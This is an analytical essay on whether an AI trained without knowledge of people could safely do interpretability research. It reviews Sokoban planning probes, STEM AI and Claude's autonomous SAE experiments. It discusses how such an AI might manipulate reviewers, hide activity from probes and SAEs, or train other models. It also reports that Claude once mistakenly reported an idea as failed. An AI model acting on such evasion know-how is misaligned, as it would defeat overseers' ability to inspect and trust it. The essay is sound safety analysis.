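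The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it comes mostly from examples. In some, the network starts with an obvious but blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one. The predicted routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, as one would expect if it used the time to improve its plan.

To test whether the plan influences behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network plan the long route, and counted how often the agent solved the level that way:

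| Layer changed | Agent takes long route (%) | Random directions (%) | Box takes long route (%) | Random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but the results are still strong evidence that the network acts on the routes the probes found. The experiment goes further than the work on Leela's look-ahead, because the researchers could replace one complete plan with another and watch the agent carry it out.

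In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the algorithm from the weights of a similar network. Some weights extend a route forwards from a box, others extend it backwards from a marked square, and obstacles send a negative signal back along routes that fail. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4.

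Language models plan too, and researchers can test this in a similar way. Claude completed a rhyming couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned word "fight" with "light" before Claude wrote the line, the line ended with "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

### Goals in games and in assistants

A Sokoban network resembles an assistant more in its plans than in its goals. The network gets its goal from the box targets marked on the board, much as an assistant gets its task from a user's instruction. In both cases, researchers can study how the model turns a given goal into steps.

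Safety researchers worry more about goals that are not in the input. Training might teach an assistant to seek approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful, and the two goals could produce the same behaviour in most conversations. Bush and colleagues did not study this problem, since their interventions changed the route but not the destination. Jenner was similarly unsure whether Leela aims to win.

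Researchers could study hidden goals in Sokoban by training an agent only on levels where the marked squares are in the top row. The agent might learn to push boxes onto marked squares or to push them to the top, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. Researchers would try to predict from its activations which goal it had learned, then move the marked squares to see whether the prediction was right. This would fairly test whether a method can distinguish two goals, without human data.

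An assistant's possible goals are much harder to list in advance. Many of them, such as pleasing a user or avoiding correction by an overseer, concern people. The goals may also change as the assistant's character drifts during a conversation. A method that can tell marked squares from the top row might still fail to tell helpfulness from a desire for approval, because that distinction requires representing what people want and what they will notice.

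## Whether an AI could do this work without learning about people

The argument for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI predates most of the experiments on chess and protein models. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) observed that most practical work on AI safety relied on systems that learn what people want or approve of. They asked researchers to put more effort into approaches that avoid this.

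### Looking good and being good

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI knows nothing about people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people examine the design before building it. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than it suits the city. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

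Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals for better sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and half are real improvements. If reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good proposals and 10 per cent of the bad ones, they accept 45 good and 5 bad, so 90 per cent of accepted proposals are good. Now suppose the AI learns to present bad proposals so well that reviewers accept 60 per cent of them. They then accept 45 good and 30 bad, so only 60 per cent of accepted proposals are good, although the reviewers are as careful as before.

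Some of the problem remains even without human models. Reviewers who reject a flawed design will adjust the AI and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people revise the AI, not while the AI searches for an answer.

They also worry about mistakes in building the AI. If a bug reverses the sign of an AI's objective, the result is less frightening when the objective is solving puzzles than when it is human welfare. A good psychological model of people would also help a faulty AI find loopholes in its security, hide its activity or manipulate its overseers. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. It might also contain a subsystem with its own goals, though they think human modelling makes such a subsystem only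 slightly more likely.

Independent checking matters more now that AI systems do research and review each other's results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research agents make correlated errors because they share weights, training processes and data. A science-only AI might make different errors from a language model, which would make agreement between the two more informative, but nobody has built such an AI to test this.

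### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability methods to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. The main benefit would be that a model without a complex picture of human behaviour could not trick people nearly as well.

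Hubinger thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably still be dangerous, because some aims, such as gaining resources, help with almost any goal and could bring it into conflict with people. He hopes that developers could prevent such aims from arising in practice, and that this would be easier if the AI had no models of people. He expects that restricting an AI to STEM would rule out many applications, but notes that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything another kind of AI would provide.

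He is most negative about using STEM AI for safety research. He writes that it is the only one of the 11 proposals that "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety depends on its not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. It could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building other AIs, without making those AIs any safer. He suggests using it for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but doubts that this would work.

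This verdict seems too strong if alignment work includes interpretability. Finding the features that Othello-GPT uses to track a board doesn't require knowledge of people, although deciding what an AI should value does. Hubinger's proposal depends on transparency tools, so a STEM AI could in principle improve the tools that its developers use to check it. The developers would need to test those tools on other networks first, since a flaw in a tool could hide problems in the AI that designed it.

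### What performance would cost

An AI needs information about what people want before it can do it. Picking one goal out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of remaining goals. A rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies little of this information, but designing a good transit system requires a lot of it, including where people travel, what they can afford and what annoys them. An AI that has all this information understands people fairly well, even if its developers never meant to teach it about them.

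This objection is serious for a general assistant but weaker for an AI that improves SAEs, because a formula can supply most of the bits. For example, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes instructions for coding agents to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity on new data without changing the language model's behaviour. The improvement must hold for two families of language model. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly asked for ways to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on people.

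A science-only AI might do badly even at a precisely defined task. Imitating people is a quick way to learn to reason, and an AI that had to learn by trial and error instead would probably cost more to train and learn less. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modelling people may be the best way to get high performance on some tasks.

All the evidence that AI can automate safety research comes from systems trained on human text. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to counter ten problems, including deception and flattery. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then searched the web, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and received a score. Some scores came from fixed rules and others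 from a language model judge.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results, but they may still have relied on human ideas, since Chen and colleagues point out that every run began with the same survey of published work.

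A developer who chose a science-only AI would therefore accept a weaker researcher to get more trustworthy results. This would be hard to sustain as a general policy, because a competitor could build the stronger system. But the developer could use both, and keep the science-only AI for work where an independent answer is worth the extra resources.

### What oversight would cost

Keeping an AI from learning about people also limits how they can supervise its thinking. If supervisors reward or correct its reasoning, the AI learns what they consider good reasoning, and so forms a model of them. A program can often grade its results instead, but without corrections to its reasoning, the AI may reach good results by methods that nobody understands or would have approved.

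Supervisors could avoid part of this problem by inspecting the AI's reasoning without training it on what they find. Inspection might also be simpler for a science-only AI, because supervisors would only have to distinguish thoughts about people from thoughts about neural networks, and any thought about people would be a warning sign. If an AI is allowed to model people, supervisors have to distinguish honest uses of that knowledge from manipulative ones, which may look almost the same inside the network.

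However, this reply depends on humans being able to read the AI's activations, because an AI trained without English could not write out its reasoning for them. AlphaZero is a discouraging precedent, since human concepts explain little of what happens in its later layers. Inspecting the AI might therefore be beyond current methods, even if it is easy in principle.

### Four premises

The claim that a science-only AI could help make language models safer, by developing interpretability methods, has four premises:

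1. The models it studies contain nothing about people.
2. It can develop methods on those models without learning about people in some other way.
3. The methods also work on language models.
4. Someone else can apply them to language models.

The opening premise is true of some of the models researchers have studied. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, and AlphaZero learned from its own games. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. But the premise is false of Chess-GPT, which learned to estimate players' skill from their moves, so developers would have to check how each network's training data was produced.

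Kumar and Garrabrant add that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. An AI that studies Othello-GPT could infer that somebody likes games on an 8 × 8 board, but it is hard to see how the AI could use this to manipulate anyone. The other materials it needs for the research are a greater concern.

### What Claude used to improve sparse autoencoders

The closest existing case to a science-only AI improving SAEs involves a language model. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features. In each round, Claude thought of a change, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. Each SAE took about 20 minutes to train.

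The best SAE before this had an F1 score of 0.88, while a probe trained with the correct answers scored 0.97. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional advice. The average match between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. These were the changes that helped:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start with more active features and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code |
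| Block most training signals between the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE | An option in his code, which he also hinted at |
| Correct the feature strengths after a first estimate | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples | A paper that Claude found |
| Sort features by how often they are active | Chanin's suggestion |

The correction in the middle row adapts an algorithm called LISTA. A standard SAE estimates every feature's strength in one step, so two overlapping features can each receive credit for the other. The new version rebuilds the activation from its first estimate, calculates what the reconstruction got wrong, and adjusts the strengths:

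new strengths = old strengths + η × encoder(*x* − *x̂*)

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the first reconstruction and η sets the size of the correction. The SAE then applies its sparsity rule again.

For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both have a true strength of 1. The activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes the activation's dot product with each direction estimates both strengths at 1.6. The reconstruction is then (2.56, 1.28), which is too large by (0.96, 0.48). The dot product of this error with each direction is 0.96, so with η at 0.3, the value Claude used, both estimates fall by about 0.29 to 1.31, which is still too high but much closer to 1.

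When Claude used more than three rounds of correction, or let training choose η, the SAE explained more of the variance but its features matched the true ones less well. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the same result there would probably have looked like an improvement. This is a good reason to develop methods where the true features are known.

### An audit of the inputs

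Now suppose that a science-only AI has to improve SAEs on Othello-GPT, and a program scores its work by how well the features identify pieces and reconstruct the board. The AI could need all of the following:

| Input | What it reveals about people | Replacement | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT and its training games | Almost nothing | None needed | None |
| Test positions | Nothing, if a program plays random moves | None needed | None |
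| Board labels | Which properties people think matter | All simple properties that a program can derive from the rules | More computing and more accidental matches |
| Instructions | What the developers want | A numerical objective | Anything missing from the formula is ignored |
| Code | How programmers name, explain and organise things | Code without comments or meaningful names | Harder to understand and repair |
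| Papers | How researchers argue and what persuades them | Equations and algorithms only | Loss of explanations, and a lot of work to extract them |
| Automatic labels | Human concepts, by way of a language model | Rules fitted to the true board | Features that fit no rule stay unexplained |
| Human ratings | What people find clear or natural | Scores against the true board | No check that people can understand the features |
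| Feedback on results | What reviewers notice and what they miss | Scores on hidden games | The AI may exploit flaws in the scores |

Papers and code are the hardest to replace. Every improvement in Chanin's experiment came from a human paper, human code or a human suggestion. A paper on sparse coding doesn't cover fear or loyalty, but it is still human text. An AI that read thousands of such papers would also learn which graphs, comparisons and phrases convince other researchers. That knowledge makes an independent audit less reliable, because a science-only AI with an ordinary technical library could know no psychology and still be good at making a weak result look strong.

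Developers could give the science-only AI a library of algorithms without the surrounding prose. LISTA can be written in a few lines of mathematics, and an AI could discover the gradual reduction in active features by trying different settings. But someone would have to choose what goes into the library. Chanin had never heard of LISTA before Claude found it, so a library he compiled would not have included it. A language model could instead select the papers and reduce each one to its algorithms. The science-only AI would then see the language model's choices but not its writing.

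Automatic labels are much easier to give up, because on Othello a program can check a rule such as "this square holds an opponent's disc" more strictly than a language model can. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that SAEBench uses automatic labels to score features on language models. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found that such labels resemble the ones people write, so they would bring human concepts with them. This is the reason to leave them out, rather than cost, since labelling 8,192 Othello features would cost between $7 and $46 at EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300 to $8,500 for 1.5 million features.

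Features can also be scored without descriptions where no exact board exists. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing methods to do this and compares the scores with human judgements. A science-only AI could use such a score without seeing those judgements, although people would have needed them to choose the score.

Scores have weaknesses that human reviewers might notice. The coverage score for Othello penalises features that detect combinations of pieces, so an AI that tried to maximise it would learn to avoid such features and might produce a worse method. Correcting the score takes judgement, but the people who revise it can give the AI only the new formula, without their reasons. Designing good scores is a large part of the work. Anthropic concluded from its experiments with automated researchers that it is replacing the proposing and testing of ideas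 as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

Feedback can teach an AI about its reviewers, although it looks like the most harmless input. A decision to accept or reject a result carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 decisions carry at most 1,000 bits, but those bits are about what reviewers fail to notice. Written comments contain many more. Automatic scores avoid this but don't provide the useful advice that reviewers can. In one of Claude's experiments, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A program could catch this particular error by confirming that the change altered the SAE's output, but someone would have to think of that test in advance.

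Another problem is that an AI can mistake luck for progress. If it tries 150 useless changes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will. Chanin suspects that some of Claude's progress came from fitting one particular set of artificial data. On Othello, developers could train several more networks from different random starting points and reserve them for a final test, which would take only computing time and reveal nothing about people.

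On this audit, a program could take over nearly all the testing, but removing human influence from the AI's background knowledge would be slow and would probably make it a worse researcher. The premise that developing methods requires no content about people is therefore plausible for Othello if "content about people" means only psychology, but doubtful if it includes knowing how to persuade a reviewer.

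### From Othello to language models

The transfer premise has the least support. Only one method and one finding from other networks have clearly carried over to language models, both with qualifications, and Claude's improvements have not yet clearly done so. The LISTA correction seemed to break SAEs on language models when η was 0.3, and at lower values Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. Different measures in SAEBench often gave conflicting results. Properly testing a single change could cost more than $1,000 in computing, so it may be cheaper to find an improvement on artificial data than to learn whether it holds on language models.

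He thinks sorting features by frequency almost certainly helps on language models, but he has not proved it. Another researcher's team of Claude agents reached an F1 score of 0.989 on the same benchmark by discarding active features that did not contribute to the reconstruction. That method had not been tested on SAEBench either.

If a method works on language models, handing it over should be simple. A better SAE, for example, is code that a person or a language model can run without the AI that wrote it. People would still have to decide which features matter for safety, because an AI that knows nothing about deception cannot identify the feature that represents it.

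The difficulty comes when a method fails and the science-only AI has to repair it. The obvious solution, letting the AI work on activations from a language model as the agents in *The Agentic Scientist* do, could teach it about people. Those activations encode human text, and an SAE is meant to extract the concepts in them, so an AI that got good at this task could learn those concepts too.

It would be safer for someone else to run the tests and return only the scores, but a poor score would give the AI little information about what went wrong. The testers could also build new artificial data that reproduces the cause of the failure. For instance, if the LISTA correction fails because features overlap more heavily in language models, they could increase the overlap in the artificial data until the correction fails there too. *SynthSAEBench* already includes overlapping features, correlated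 features, and broad features that contain narrower ones. The AI would learn how often unnamed features occur together, but it would learn far less about people from this than from the text.

Language models will probably do much of this intermediate work. Chen and colleagues' agents already run such experiments, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do SAE research on their own. People would then have to trust the language model's account of the results, so the problem of independent checking would return. It might be a smaller problem, because supervising a test of a finished method is easier than supervising open-ended research.

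### Recovering withheld knowledge

All of this assumes that knowledge left out of training stays out of the model. Developers of some biological models already leave out data that might help someone cause harm. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that this may not be enough by itself to protect a model whose weights are public. In some cases further training quickly restored the missing knowledge, and the model's activations could contain relevant information even before that training. They also note that leaving out data has sometimes worked better in language models.

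For a science-only AI, the risk from further training depends mainly on who controls the weights. A thief could train it on human text, and so could the developer, perhaps to make it easier to talk to. The other result is more worrying because it suggests that a model can acquire some knowledge indirectly from the remaining data. Science and engineering contain a lot of indirect information about people. Medicine describes their bodies, traffic engineering records when they travel, and cockpit design reflects what they overlook when tired.

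Developers could measure how well the exclusion works by training probes for facts about people and by counting how many examples of human choices the AI needs before it predicts new ones as well as a model trained on such choices from the start. If it needs only a few hundred, leaving out the data has done little more than delay its learning about people. A very capable AI with access to the outside world might collect those examples itself if they helped it reach its goals, so the protection is likely to be greatest for moderately capable systems without such access.

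### What an AI might learn about itself

Unlike in most other sciences, an AI doing interpretability studies systems like itself. If the AI is a transformer, what it discovers about attention heads in Othello-GPT may also be true of its own. If it understood its own weights as well as researchers understand those of the Sokoban network, it could look for similar ways to extend its own abilities.

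It could also learn how people inspect networks. An AI that knows how probes and SAEs work, and where they fail, could more easily hide something from them. It would not need a model of human psychology to do this. Knowing the inspection methods and having a general idea that some agent is using them may be enough. Studying networks that plan and pursue goals, such as the Sokoban ones, would teach it part of that idea.

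Hubinger raised a related problem in 2020. A STEM AI that considers only the problems it is given could still create another model that considers other things. Most scientific work rarely involves creating models, but interpretability research routinely involves training new networks. Developers could limit the size of any network the AI trains and the data used to train it. An SAE for Othello-GPT could be trained within these limits because it is small and needs only Othello activations.

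They could also deny the AI access to its own weights and the means to retrain itself. General knowledge about transformers is much less useful without these, and language models that do research already have that knowledge and also know a great deal about people. Giving the AI a different architecture from the networks it studies would mean that fewer of its discoveries applied to itself. But its methods have to work on language models, and the more widely they apply, the more likely they are to apply to the AI as well.
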